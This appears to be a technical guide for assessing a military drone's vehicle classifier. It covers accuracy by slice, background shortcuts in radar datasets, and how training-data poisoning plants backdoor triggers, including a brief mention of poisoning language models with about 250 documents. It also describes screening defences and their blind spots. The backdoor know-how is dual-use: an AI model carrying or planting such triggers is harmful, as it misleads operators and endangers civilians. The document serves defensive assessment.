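A slice is the part of a test set that shares a condition, such as all the images with snow. Suppose the developer has now gathered a test set of 2,000 images, 90% from the desert and 10% from snow, and the classifier gets 98% of the desert images and 30% of the snow images right. The overall accuracy is

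0.90 × 0.98 + 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.912,

or 91.2%. If the contract requires 90%, the drone passes, although it names only three vehicles in ten correctly in snow. The overall figure also depends on the mix. With equal numbers of desert and snow images, the same classifier would score 64%.

The assessor should therefore ask for accuracy by slice, but slices are often small. Suppose that after retraining, the classifier gets 36 of 40 new snow images right. That is 90%, but another 40 images might have given 80% or 95%. The Wilson interval is a standard way to express this uncertainty. If *p* is the observed share of correct answers, *n* is the number of images and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence, the interval runs between the two values of

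[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

For 36 out of 40, this comes to (0.948 ± 0.105) / 1.096, or about 77% to 96%. If the unit needs 85% in snow, forty images are too few to show whether the classifier meets the requirement. With 360 right out of 400, the interval would narrow to about 87% to 93%, and the classifier would meet it. The simpler formula in many textbooks, *p* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), is unsafe here because for 40 right out of 40 it gives an interval of zero width, which wrongly implies that the classifier is certain to be perfect.

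Some requirements concern rare errors. The unit may insist, for instance, that the drone call a civilian car a tank less than 1% of the time. If the true failure rate were exactly 1%, the chance of getting through *n* trials without a failure would be 0.99ⁿ. To claim a rate below 1% at 95% confidence, the assessor needs that chance to be no more than 5%, so that a classifier right at the limit would seldom pass by luck. This takes 299 trials without a failure, or 473 trials if one failure is allowed. Forty trials without a failure support only the claim that the rate is below about 7%.

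The assessor must fix the number of trials in advance, because anyone who restarts the count after each failure will eventually reach 299 without one. The trials must also be independent. The 299 frames from a ten-second video of one car are closer to one trial than to 299.

Testing all 180 combinations on the drone's list 299 times each would take 53,820 images, and nobody will collect that many for a small drone. It makes sense to concentrate the images on combinations where an error would endanger civilians or where the enemy is most likely to go, and to accept wider intervals elsewhere. The report should list combinations without test images as untested. With 180 combinations, about nine of the 95% intervals will miss the true value by chance, so if a single combination does badly, the assessor should test it on new images before blaming the training data.

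### Testing for shortcuts

Slice tests reveal a failure only in conditions that somebody thought to include, so it also helps to test directly whether the classifier relies on something other than the vehicle. People often illustrate this danger with an unverified story about a military network that seemed to recognise tanks but had learned the weather, because all the photographs with tanks came from days with the same kind of sky. An assessor shouldn't cite the story as evidence, because it has no dataset or experiment that anyone could check.

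MSTAR, a set of radar images of ten military vehicles from the 1990s, has been the main benchmark for radar classifiers of such vehicles for over 25 years. Networks usually train on images taken at a depression angle of 17°, are tested on images taken at 15°, and score about 99%. However, *Learning Invariant Representation via Contrastive Feature Alignment* (2023) points out that the images of one vehicle type often share a single background. The clutter (the radar echoes from the ground around the vehicle) can therefore reveal the class. Shaya trained a network on images with the central 96 by 96 of their 128 by 128 pixels blacked out, which left a frame of ground 16 pixels wide and no vehicle. The network was right 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Shaya is a single author reporting three runs per result, but the finding agrees with warnings about MSTAR that go back to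 2004.

ATRNet-STAR criticises MSTAR for using a single grass field, and its own images come from five scenes. Shaya's network still reached 63.3% accuracy on those images with the vehicle blacked out, where guessing would give 2.5%. However, the official split is random, so nearly identical patches of ground probably appear in both the training and test sets, and the background may reveal less about the vehicle's class than that accuracy suggests.

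Shaya covered every vehicle with a black square of the same size, in training and in testing. A mask fitted to each vehicle would have let the network identify the class from the mask's shape, since a long rectangle would mean a bus and a short one a car. Shaya also adjusted the contrast using only the visible pixels. Because vehicles in ATRNet-STAR aren't always in the centre, Shaya trained another network on the position of the mask alone. It reached 5.2% accuracy, so position revealed very little about the class.

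This experiment requires retraining and measures how much the background could teach a network. A finished network may use more or less of it. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, measured what eight trained networks took from each part of an MSTAR image. They divided the image into vehicle (V), radar shadow (S) and clutter (C), replaced parts of it with noise in every possible combination, and recorded the network's raw score *v* for the correct class. Clutter's contribution is the average amount by which adding it raises the score:

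φ(C) = ⅓[*v*(C) − *v*(∅)] + ⅙[*v*(C,V) − *v*(V)] + ⅙[*v*(C,S) − *v*(S)] + ⅓[*v*(C,V,S) − *v*(V,S)],

where ∅ is an image of noise alone. The fractions give equal weight to every order in which the three parts could be added. This quantity is the Shapley value, which comes from game theory, where it divides a group's winnings among its players.

Clutter supplied between 27% and 50% of the total contribution, depending on the network, and outweighed the vehicle in four of the eight networks. The network that relied most on clutter also had the highest test accuracy, 98.19%, so selecting a model by test accuracy would have favored the one most dependent on clutter. The exact shares depend on the noise used to replace a missing part, and the outlines of the parts didn't always fit the real images.

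Li and colleagues trace some of the networks' reliance on clutter to brightness. For each vehicle type, the ratio of vehicle brightness to ground brightness was similar in the training and test images. When they randomised this ratio, the networks relied less on clutter, but the larger ones still used its texture.

A test set that contains the same shortcut as the training data will hide it. Scharf, Trenti and colleagues (2026), in *Quantum-Inspired Robust and Scalable SAR Object Classification*, planted a shortcut by multiplying the background of MSTAR images by a barely visible noise pattern, a different one for each vehicle class. Their model, a compact alternative to a neural network, scored 99.86% on test images with the patterns and 82.18% on images without them. When they trained it on unaltered MSTAR images, it relied mainly on the vehicle, so models don't always rely on a background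 that reveals the class. A shortcut may also work like a backdoor if the enemy can reproduce the feature it depends on.

An assessor who receives only the finished model file can hide the background or the vehicle at test time. Shaya cites an MSTAR study by Belloni and colleagues in which removing the clutter cut a classifier's accuracy from 98% to 33%, and masking the vehicle cut it to 27%. The blank area itself may have caused part of the fall, because the classifier had not been trained on images with large blank areas. Shaya's network, which was trained on images with the surroundings blacked out, reached 98.5% on such images.

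Swapping the background avoids the blank areas and suits the drone better, because its software crops the image closely around the vehicle before classifying it, and a fixed square would cover nearly the whole crop. The assessor traces the outline of each tank in the sand pictures and pastes the tank onto grass or a street. Pasting leaves traces at the edges, so a second set should show the same tanks pasted onto other patches of sand. If the classifier recognises 95% of the tanks on the new sand and 70% on grass, the change of ground caused the drop. Shaya reports that Geng and colleagues found that swapping the clutter in MSTAR images reduced accuracy to between 50% and 60%.

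Pre-training on radar images clearly isn't a reason to skip the test, though a supplier may argue that a backbone pre-trained on enough radar data can already recognize vehicles. Shaya tested SARATR-X, a model pre-trained on about 180,000 radar images. With the vehicle blacked out, it still scored 79.2% on MSTAR, almost six points more than a network pre-trained on ordinary photographs. On the full images, both scored 99.1%. Shaya fine-tuned each network with only one recipe, so the ranking could change with another.

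Removing a shortcut may recover little of the lost accuracy. In Shaya's change of scene, blacking out the surroundings in both training and test images raised accuracy from 22.8% to 30.8%, so the background had been causing some of the errors. But this recovered only 8 of the 74 points lost. Some of the remaining loss may be due to ground that was still visible, since the unmasked square was 80 pixels wide and the typical vehicle's box only 45. Whatever the cause, a developer who has removed a shortcut based on the sand behind tanks still needs photographs of tanks in snow.

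## How poisoned training data change a classifier

An attacker can deliberately create a shortcut by altering pictures or labels until some feature is associated with the label they want. Training treats that feature in the same way as the sand behind the drone's tanks, which became a likely shortcut by accident.

### How a trigger becomes a rule

Suppose somebody at the contractor takes 50 of the 4,000 tank pictures, pastes a yellow panel onto each tank's roof and changes each label to "civilian car". Those 50 pictures are 0.25% of the drone's 20,000 training images.

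A simplified model with only two classes shows what training does with them. Let *v* be 1 if a tank picture contains the panel and 0 if it doesn't, and let the network's leaning towards "car" be

*s* = *a* + *b v*,

where *a* stands for everything else in the picture and *b* is the weight on the panel. The network gives "car" a score of 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)) and "tank" the remainder. The loss, added up over all 4,000 pictures, is

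3,950 ln(1 + e^*a*) + 50 ln(1 + e^(−(*a* + *b*))).

Without the panels, the 50 wrong labels would have almost no effect. The term with *b* would drop out, and training could lower the loss only to about 269, by giving every tank a car score of 50/4,000, or 1.25%. The classifier would still call all of them tanks. With the panels, setting *a* = −5 and *b* = 10 gives a plain tank a car score of 0.7% and a tank with the panel 99.3%, and the loss falls to about 27.

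Training reaches this solution because no picture pushes *b* down. The slope of the loss with respect to *b* is −50(1 − *p*), where *p* is the current car score of the panelled tanks. As long as *p* is small, all 50 pictures push *b* upwards. The 3,950 clean pictures keep *a* low but have no effect on *b*, because *v* is zero in all of them. The classifier also stays accurate on tanks without a panel, because *b* doesn't affect their scores and losing 50 of 4,000 correct examples hardly changes *a*.

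A real network does not start with *v*, so its early layers have to learn to detect yellow panels from pixels. If the 50 pictures show different tanks in different places, the panel is the simplest thing they have in common, and learning one rule for it takes less adjustment than memorising each picture. Memorising the pictures would also lower the loss, but the panel would then have no effect on how the network classifies a new tank. Over 30 passes, the network processes 1,500 pictures with the panel in total, counting repeats.

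Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg introduced backdoor attacks in *BadNets* (2017). A survey, *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), reports that Gu and colleagues stamped a visible patch, the trigger, onto a few training images and relabelled them. The attack then almost always succeeded, and ordinary accuracy was almost unchanged. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) describes the same two aims for an attacker, which are to make the classifier give the target label to inputs containing the trigger and to keep its performance on normal inputs unchanged.

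### Wrong labels without a trigger

A cruder attack changes labels at random. If 400 of the 4,000 tank pictures carry wrong labels spread evenly over the other four classes, the best prediction for a typical tank is about 90% "tank" and 2.5% for each other class, so the network still chooses "tank". Real networks also memorise some of the wrong labels, which lowers their accuracy, but random flipping must change many labels to do serious damage, and that damage shows in the ordinary accuracy score.

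An attacker needs fewer wrong labels if they all change one class to one other class. Dahme (2025), in *Poisoned Acoustics*, tested this on a classifier that identifies vehicles by their sound. The dataset had about 9,600 recordings from road junctions in Melbourne, divided into six classes, and about 84% of the recordings were of cars. Dahme relabelled 48 truck recordings as cars, which is 0.5% of the dataset, and trained a small network three times. On average, the network classified 95.7% of the trucks in the test set as cars, while its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%.

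The training set held only about 182 trucks, so the 48 recordings were roughly a quarter of the class. A classifier that labelled everything "car" would score about 84%, so the untampered network can't have been much good at the other five classes. Yet Dahme gives its rate of mistaking trucks for cars only as "≈0%", which is surprising for such a weak model. The run with 2% poisoning also supposedly flipped 192 trucks, more than the training set contained. A quarter of a class shouldn't outweigh the other three quarters unless the network could already barely tell trucks from cars. The experiment shows that a small, badly represented class is fragile, but it's poor evidence that poisoning 0.5% of the training data is enough in general.

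Dahme's explanation of why the overall score didn't move is sounder, because it is simple arithmetic. If a class makes up a share β of the test set and the attack doesn't affect the other classes, even total failure on that class lowers overall accuracy by at most β. For the trucks, that is 2.7 percentage points. Missing every tank would lower accuracy by up to 20 points in a drone test with 20% tanks, which would be easy to notice, but by at most one point in a test that imitates city traffic, with 1% tanks.

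The remedy is to ask for a confusion matrix, a table that shows how often the classifier gives each label to each true class. Dahme notes that this reveals flipped labels but not a backdoor. The matrix is also reliable only if the test labels are correct. The drone's contractor labelled every image, including those the developer held back for testing. If the same person relabelled tanks as cars in both the training and test sets, the matrix would count the classifier's mistakes as correct answers. The assessor should have someone unconnected to the contractor relabel a sample of the test images without seeing the existing labels.

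### Correct labels and ordinary objects

Attackers who buy expired web domains or stage scenes for the camera can't change the labels, so they are limited to clean-label poisoning, in which every label matches the one a human would give. Liezenga and colleagues consider this the more realistic scenario, but point out that the alterations must affect training without people noticing them.

Poisoning is harder when the labels are correct, because the slope from the tank example can be much smaller. A relabelled tank with a car score of 1% pushes the panel's weight upwards with a strength of 0.99. A real car with a panel on its roof is easy to recognise without the panel, so it may already have a car score of 99% and push the weight upwards with a strength of only 0.01.

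In an early experiment, Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019, *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*) laid a faint pattern over correctly labelled pictures of one handwritten digit. The attack weakened rapidly when they altered less than 20% of that digit's pictures, and they contrast this with the 1–4% of samples that suffice when the attacker can also change labels. The gap may be smaller than it looks, because a fifth of one digit's pictures is only about 2% of a ten-digit dataset. If the 1–4% refers to the whole dataset, the two attacks need similar numbers of pictures. Later work strengthened attacks that leave the labels correct, known as clean-label attacks. Abbasi and colleagues credit Turner, Tsipras and Madry (2019) with altering the pictures so that their labels stay plausible while the backdoor becomes much harder to spot.

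*Poison Frogs!* (2018), by Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, introduced a clean-label attack that uses no trigger. The attacker chooses one picture for the finished model to misclassify, then alters training pictures of another class so that the network's internal representations of them nearly match that of the chosen picture. When the network learns the correct label for the altered pictures, it gives the chosen picture that label too. This threatens systems that will receive a known picture again, such as a face-recognition gate. It matters less for the drone, which will hardly ever receive the exact picture the attacker prepared for.

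A trigger can also be an ordinary object. Abbasi and colleagues list sunglasses, T-shirts, Post-it notes and reflections in glass among the triggers that researchers have tried. A military equivalent might be a rolled tarpaulin on the turret or a row of fuel drums on the rear deck. The contractor could then relabel the tanks that already carry drums, without altering the images. The images would look normal, and only comparing them with their labels would reveal the attack.

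### The test on military vehicles

Liezenga and colleagues ran the closest published experiment to the drone's case, using their own vehicle photographs. They adapted BadDet, an existing attack on object detectors. They put a colourful patch in the top-left corner of some training images and changed their labels to "military truck". They then fine-tuned two pre-trained detectors and tested each on clean images and on images with the patch. The table gives ranges because they repeated this for nine patch sizes.

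| Detector | Poisoned share of training images | Attack success rate | F1 score on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv10 | 0% | – | 94.9% |
| YOLOv10 | 20% | 5.2–10.0% | 87.9–92.2% |
| YOLOv10 | 30% | 17.3–39.4% | 79.9–86.1% |
| YOLOv10 | 40% | 37.1–49.5% | 64.6–76.7% |
| YOLOv3 | 0% | – | 94.2% |
| YOLOv3 | 30% | 17.3–28.9% | 77.4–86.0% |
| YOLOv3 | 40% | 35.0–52.2% | 62.0–75.1% |

With 20% of the training images poisoned, the attack succeeded at most 10% of the time, and the detector's score on clean images had already dropped by about 3 to 7 points. With 40% poisoned, it succeeded at most about half the time, but the detector was so damaged that any acceptance test would have rejected it. BadDet had reported higher success rates on everyday photographs, 48.5% and 75.7% on two standard collections with 30% poisoning.

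The success rates in the table, though modest, probably overstate the attack's effect. Liezenga and colleagues noticed that their poisoned detectors also labelled many vehicles as trucks when there was no patch in the image, often as frequently as when there was one. A detector trained on that many false "truck" labels tends to predict "truck" with or without the patch. Some of the apparent success, and perhaps most of it, therefore comes from label flipping alone, and the experiment doesn't establish that the detectors learned to associate the patch with trucks.

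One possible reason is that the patch was in the corner of the image, while a detector classifies a vehicle mainly from the pixels around it. The drone's software would remove such a patch altogether when it crops the image to the vehicle. To work on the drone, a trigger has to be on the vehicle or right beside it.

An assessor should therefore never accept an attack success rate without the matching rate for the same scenes without the trigger. What counts is the difference:

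trigger effect = share given the target label with the trigger − share given it without.

In a further run, Dahme also stamped a bright square onto the spectrograms (plots of frequency against time) that the network received for the poisoned recordings. The square had no effect as a trigger. The network classified 94.87% of trucks as cars both with and without it, so the high error rate was not evidence of a backdoor.

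### Radio signals, radar images and the seabed

The figures for radio look much worse for the defender. *Physical Backdoor Attack Against Deep Learning-based Modulation Classification* (Salmi and Bogucka, 2026) describes an attack on a network that identifies which of 11 modulation schemes (ways of carrying bits on a radio wave) a signal uses. The attacker makes parts of a signal slightly too strong, so the transmitter's own power amplifier clips them, and the resulting distortion serves as the trigger. After Salmi and Bogucka poisoned and relabelled 5% of 10,000 short blocks of signal, the network classified about 95% of triggered signals as the attacker's chosen scheme. Two earlier attacks needed 12% and 15% poisoning to do as well. On clean signals, the poisoned network performed within about 2% of an untampered one.

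The attack's success rate stayed above 92% as Salmi and Bogucka varied the noise from about six times the signal's strength to a tenth of it. However, the whole experiment was simulated, and no radio sent anything. "Physical" here means that the manipulation happens before transmission. To activate the backdoor, the attacker has to transmit an imitation of the distortion at the same time as a genuine signal. Salmi and Bogucka rely on an earlier paper for the effect of the air on that transmission, which found that fading doesn't affect triggers.

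Salmi and Bogucka's threat model also has a gap. They argue that physical manipulation is more practical because stored datasets in secure systems are hard to access, yet their attacker changes the labels and even trains the model. If a military receiver records an enemy's transmissions for training, the enemy controls the signals but not the labels. It would need an accomplice among the labellers or a clean-label attack, which Salmi and Bogucka didn't test.

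*Noise-Aware and Dynamically Adaptive Federated Defense Framework for SAR Image Target Recognition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed figures for SAR. It studies federated learning, in which several sites train a shared model by exchanging weight updates instead of images. Ten simulated sites divided up the MSTAR images of military vehicles, and the malicious sites added a small pattern resembling a bright radar reflection to some of their images and relabelled them. Without a defence, the attack succeeded 88.5% of the time when malicious sites poisoned 10% of their images and 97.3% when they poisoned 30%. Accuracy on clean images fell from 91.2% to 85.3% between those two settings.

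In a separate comparison, one malicious site out of ten was enough for the attack to succeed 85.2% of the time, while accuracy on clean images was 92.8%. This should worry anyone planning to train a classifier jointly with allies, because no partner can inspect the others' images. Grainy radar noise also helps hide a faint pattern. The result is less relevant to a classifier trained by a single developer who can inspect all the data.

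In *CMo-IABA*, Zeng, Wei and colleagues (2026) used an automatic search to find effective, hard-to-see triggers for SAR classifiers. They report that these triggers outperformed five existing attacks on six types of network, in tests on MSTAR and a collection of ship images. They also call theirs the first backdoor attack on SAR image classifiers, although Hou and colleagues published one in the same year. Both studies used software to alter finished images. A physical trigger would have to be an object that returns the right radar echo, and *SAIPAS* (2025), a paper on evasion, states that nobody has physically demonstrated any attack on a SAR recognition system.

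Researchers have poisoned overhead photographs too. *AI Security for Geoscience and Remote Sensing* (2022) describes an attack on a land-use classifier for aerial images that used a white patch in the corner of the image as the trigger. *OOBA*, which concerns detectors for such imagery, argues that attacks designed for everyday photographs transfer poorly to pictures taken from above. This may be partly why results on standard datasets are a poor guide to results on military ones, though the drone's low, slanting views fall somewhere between everyday and overhead photographs.

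Published backdoor attacks on sonar are hard to find. The nearest work, *Exploring the impact of erroneous labels on synthetic aperture sonar classifier performance* by Gerg and Cowen, deals with accidental labelling errors in detailed sonar images of the seabed. Hardly anybody seems to have tried to backdoor a sonar classifier, so a supplier's claim that no such attack is known to work may well be true but is little evidence that sonar is safe.

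### Does the share or the number matter?

Suppliers like to quote the poisoned share of the whole dataset because it sounds small, but the share within a single class can be much larger. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) distinguishes the two measures. Dahme's 48 recordings made up 0.5% of the dataset but about 26% of the truck recordings.

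Whether the number or the share of poisoned pictures matters more depends on the attack. For flipped labels without a trigger, the share within the class matters more, because the wrong labels compete with the right ones for the same kind of picture. For a trigger that occurs nowhere else, the tank example suggests that the number matters more. If the developer added another 16,000 clean tank pictures, the 50 panelled ones would fall from 1.25% of the tank pictures to 0.25%, but the new pictures still wouldn't reduce the panel's weight. Each training step would include fewer panelled pictures on average, which might slow learning, but the rule would remain the best way to lower the loss.

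An ordinary object is harder to use as a trigger because it also appears in correctly labelled pictures. Suppose 250 of the drone's pictures of tanks show fuel drums on the tank, and the contractor relabels 50 of them as cars. The other 200 are still labelled as tanks, so a network that relied on the drums alone would give "car" a score of 20%. To make the drums a reliable trigger, the poisoner would have to relabel most of the pictures that contain them. An assessor who suspects a particular object should therefore count how often it occurs with each label, which takes an afternoon and requires no knowledge of neural networks.

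The best-known evidence that the number of poisoned examples matters comes from language models. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that about 250 poisoned documents could plant a backdoor in models of very different sizes, even though the larger models had trained on far more clean text. Carlini and colleagues' experiment with web images also supports this, because their 1,000 altered pictures made up only 0.00025% of the collection.

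The figure of 250 can't be assumed to hold for a vehicle classifier. A trigger in text is the same string of characters every time, while a panel on a roof looks different as the light and viewing angle change, so the network may need more examples to recognise it. But a small classifier goes through its training images dozens of times, so it might need fewer. Salmi and Bogucka's attack worked with 500 poisoned blocks of signal. Liezenga and colleagues had 1,456 images, so their 20% poisoning rate meant at most 291 poisoned images, which had very little effect. These studies don't settle the question, because they differ in the sensor, the trigger and the task as well as in the number of poisoned examples. Nobody appears to have varied the size of a military image set while keeping the number of poisoned images fixed.

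Until somebody does, no threshold is safe to write into a contract. If a supplier says that less than 1% of the drone's data could have been tampered with, that could still mean up to about 200 tampered images, four times as many as in the tank example.

### What a trigger has to survive

Most of the triggers in these experiments were tested only digitally. In the field, a trigger has to pass through air, optics and preprocessing before it reaches the classifier. Abbasi and colleagues report that physical triggers can be highly effective but are sensitive to placement, viewpoint and image quality. Once a search of the data or an intelligence tip identifies a suspected trigger, the assessor can test how sensitive it is to these factors by putting it on a real vehicle and flying the drone past it.

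A panel 70 centimetres wide takes up a tenth of the length of a seven-metre tank, so when the tank spans 60 pixels in the camera frame, the panel spans six. At three times the distance, the panel spans two pixels and its colours blur into those around it. Enlarging the cut-out to the standard 224 pixels doesn't restore the lost detail. The test should run on the converted file and cover the distances at which the unit will use the drone.

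Whether a trigger is visible depends on the viewing angle. A roof panel can't be seen from low down at the side, and a mark on the door can't be seen from overhead. Even a visible trigger appears to change shape as the drone moves round it. Shaya's results for unfamiliar radar angles suggest that a network trained on triggers seen from one angle may not respond to them from another. According to *SAIPAS*, most proposed physical attacks on SAR use corner reflectors, metal shapes that send radar waves back towards their source but return a strong echo only over a limited range of directions.

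Weather and light affect each sensor differently. Snow can cover a painted panel, rain darkens it, and fog reduces its contrast. A thermal camera may not register the paint at all if it is the same temperature as the metal and emits heat in the same way. A radio trigger is instead affected by noise, echoes from buildings and differences between receivers. Salmi and Bogucka varied the noise thoroughly, so an assessor would do better to spend the money on testing a real signal with a real receiver.

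In each condition the assessor should record the same vehicle with no panel, with the yellow panel, and with a grey panel of the same size. The grey panel is needed because anything on a roof can confuse a classifier, even one that nobody has tampered with. Suppose that from 100 metres the drone labels the tank a car in 45 of 50 trials with the yellow panel, 1 of 50 with no panel and 2 of 50 with the grey panel. The trigger effect is 88 percentage points, and the grey-panel result rules out the explanation that any large object on the roof would have the same effect. If both panels gave 45, the classifier would have a weakness that an enemy could use, but there would be no evidence that it had learned a rule for yellow panels. As with any slice test, the trials must be independent.

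Evaluators should report the trigger's effect in the condition where it was largest, and confirm it on new recordings, because the enemy can wait for a clear day to uncover the trigger panel.

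## Screening a dataset before training

An assessor can test the drone by flying it past a yellow panel, but only if someone already suspects that yellow panels are a trigger. If the attacker planted the trigger through the training data, the images used to train the network to respond to it should still be in the dataset, and searching for them is easier than guessing the trigger.

It is best to start with records and end with statistics, because reading a custody log takes an afternoon and can rule out whole routes of attack, while statistical screens need a specialist and raise many false alarms. The checks also depend on one another, since relabelling a sample achieves little if somebody can still change the labels afterwards.

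### Where each picture came from

The main official advice is *AI Data Security* (2025), an information sheet that the US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote with the FBI, the US cyber-defence agency CISA and partners in Australia, New Zealand and Britain. CISA's announcement, *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), lists the defence industry and owners of national security systems among the sheet's intended readers.

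The NSA advises developers to record where each item came from and who changed it in a signed, append-only ledger, which lets people add entries but not remove them. Whoever changes an item signs the new version, and a permanently cropped or resized picture counts as a new entry. The developer verifies the database's certificate before each training run and, if the check fails, stops the run and audits the whole database.

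A small drone project may have nothing so elaborate, but the assessor can still pick 30 pictures at random from each of the three sources and ask the developer to trace each to its original recording or download. Suppose the developer can do this for the test flights and the web images, but the contractor's 5,000 pictures arrived on a disk with no history. The missing history is itself a finding, and those pictures deserve extra attention in every later check.

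The NSA also recommends asking suppliers to certify that their data contain no known compromised material. A supplier can honestly certify this without ever having checked for poisoned images, so the assessor should ask what the supplier searched for and how.

A weaker recommendation from NSA is to add enough clean data to outnumber the poisoned examples, so that the model "forgets" them. This helps against flipped labels, but not against a trigger that appears only in poisoned pictures, such as the panel in the tank example.

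No later document seems to have replaced the 2025 sheet, but it now has a companion. In March 2026, Australia and partner agencies revised and expanded the Australian guidance on AI supply chains, according to the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026). The NSA signed the new version, but CISA did not. The guidance refers readers to the 2025 sheet for data security. Its main additions include quarantining and testing data before full adoption, according to MLex's *Seven national cybersecurity agencies revise Australian AI supply-chain risk guidelines* (2026). For the drone, that means keeping the web images and the contractor's disk on an isolated machine until they pass the checks.

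New Zealand's cyber security centre (NCSC-NZ) publishes the same guidance under the title *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*. The guidance states that prevention often works better than detection for data, which is a good reason to begin with custody. It also states that the joint reporting "confirmed" that adversaries already poison training data. "Confirmed" is too strong, because the 2025 sheet states in general terms that malicious actors do this but describes no incident.

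### Freezing and hashing the dataset

Once the developer has assembled the pictures and labels, any change to them should leave a trace. The simplest method is to store a frozen copy with a cryptographic hash of every picture. The labels need hashing too, since an attacker can relabel tanks as cars without altering the pictures.

Dahme ties the two together. For each example *i*, the software computes

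ℓ*ᵢ* = SHA-256(identifier ‖ label ‖ hashes of the files),

where SHA-256 is a standard hash function and ‖ means "followed by". It then hashes these results in pairs, hashes the new results in pairs, and continues until a single hash remains. This structure is a Merkle tree, and the last hash is its root. If somebody changes one label out of 20,000, the root changes, and Dahme's software refuses to train. Checking a single picture against the root takes about 15 hashes instead of 20,000.

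The root is short enough to print on a sheet of paper. The assessor should keep it, or give it to someone who cannot change the data, because an insider who can replace both the data and the root can hide any change. The same principle applies to signing model files.

A matching root shows that the dataset hasn't changed since the freeze. It doesn't detect earlier changes, a limit NCSC-NZ also points out for hashes of published data. Dahme lists hashes on label files as a control that catches flipped labels, but it catches only labels flipped after the hashing. The drone's contractor labels the pictures before the freeze, so a matching root can't rule out labels flipped at that stage.

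### Duplicates and metadata

Identical files have identical hashes, so exact duplicates are easy to find. Finding near-duplicates, such as a resized copy or the next frame of a video, requires software that compares how images look. The NSA recommends removing unintended duplicates, because they distort training, and keeping the training and test sets from overlapping.

The near-duplicates most worth an assessor's attention are those with different labels. Software that pastes a panel onto a tank starts from an ordinary picture, and the dataset may still contain that picture, or neighbouring frames from the same video, labelled "tank". If two nearly identical pictures are labelled "tank" and "civilian car", someone should look at both.

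A file's metadata, such as its date, camera model and editing software, can reveal that a group of images came from the same source or were edited together. If someone re-saved fifty pictures from different flights on the same evening, the reason is worth checking, though it may be harmless, such as a brightness correction. A careful attacker can forge metadata, and websites often strip it, so the absence of suspicious metadata is only weak evidence that nobody tampered with the images.

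### Relabelling a sample

Next, people unconnected to the contractor should relabel pictures without seeing the existing labels, as they would for the test set. If *k* of *N* labels are wrong and the reviewers check *n* pictures at random, the chance of missing every wrong label is about

(1 − *k*/*N*)ⁿ.

If 50 of 20,000 pictures are wrongly labelled, a sample of 400 would miss all 50 37% of the time. Reducing that chance to 5% takes a sample of about 1,200. If the main worry is tanks labelled as civilian cars, the reviewers can sample only from the 4,050 pictures with the "civilian car" label (4,000 real cars and 50 tanks), and about 240 pictures are enough to reach the same 5%. These figures assume that a reviewer recognises every tank.

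A developer who finds one wrong label still has to remove the rest of the fifty. Reviewers who need three seconds per picture could relabel all 20,000 in about 17 hours. Two people could do this in a few days, which is little work for a weapon-related system. They should also note anything odd on or beside the vehicle. Liezenga and colleagues assume that nobody will inspect a large open dataset by hand. That is true of 400 million web images, which would take one person 38 years without sleep.

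The pattern of label disagreements matters as much as their number. Tired labellers confuse military trucks with civilian ones but seldom confuse tanks with cars, so fifty tank-car errors from one account would point to sabotage or a faulty script.

### Spectral signatures

Statistical screening is for datasets too large to inspect by hand and for poisoned images that a person might miss. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) proposes a screen based on what a network learns from the suspect data.

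The developer first trains a network on all the data. Its later layers turn each picture *x* into a list of numbers *R*(*x*), the representation, which describes the picture by features the network has found useful. For each label, the screen computes the average representation *R̄* and the direction *v* in which the representations vary most. Each picture then gets the outlier score

τ = [(*R*(*x*) − *R̄*) · *v*]²,

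which is its squared distance from the average along that direction. The developer estimates the largest number of poisoned pictures that a class might contain, removes 1.5 times as many of the highest-scoring pictures, and trains a new network on the rest.

This can work because a network relies heavily on a trigger. It classifies panelled tanks as cars because of the panel and real cars as cars because of their own features, so the panelled tanks cluster apart from the real cars in the network's learned representations. Tran and colleagues found no such separation in the raw pixels.

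They tested the screen on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs with 5,000 training pictures in each of ten classes, and added 250 or 500 poisoned pictures to one class. In 14 of the 16 runs in their main comparison, the screen left ten or fewer poisoned pictures. In the worst run it left 57 of 250, but retraining still reduced the backdoor's success rate from 74.2% to 2.0%, close to the 1.2% measured on an untampered network. Accuracy on normal pictures stayed at about 92–93%.

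The drone's 50 panelled tanks would be harder to find. Poisoned pictures that make up a share ε of a class and lie at a distance Δ from the honest ones add ε(1 − ε)Δ² to the variance in the direction that separates the two groups. If Δ is 9 and the honest cars have a variance of 1 in that direction, 50 poisoned pictures (ε = 1.2%) bring the total there to only about 2. If the honest cars also have a variance of 3 in another direction, which separates cars on sand from cars in town, the screen selects the sand–town direction and removes honest cars. With 250 poisoned pictures, the total in the panel's direction would be about 5.5, and the screen would select that direction.

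Deleting the highest-scoring pictures without looking at them is also risky. If the developer allows for 200 poisoned pictures per class, the screen removes 300 from each of the five classes, even when all of them are clean. The 150 tanks photographed in town could be among the first removed, which would strengthen the link between tanks and sand. If the developer allows for too few, say 50 when there are 250, the screen removes 75 pictures and leaves at least 175 poisoned ones. An assessor should look at the highest-scoring pictures before anyone deletes them.

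### Activation clustering

Activation clustering, which Chen, Carvalho and colleagues proposed in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018), also needs a network trained on the suspect data. The screen takes the last hidden layer's output for each picture, sorts these outputs by label, reduces each one to about ten numbers and splits every class into two groups of similar pictures. It always produces two groups, even in a clean class, so someone has to decide whether one of them is poisoned.

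The relative size of the two groups is a quick clue to poisoning. In tests by Chen and colleagues, clean classes split roughly in half, or 70 to 30 at worst, while poisoned classes usually split into the poisoned pictures and the rest. The silhouette score, which measures how well two groups fit the data, is another clue. Chen and colleagues suggest treating a class as suspect if it scores above 0.10 to 0.15, but a poisoned class of warning signs scored 0.09, the same as when it was clean.

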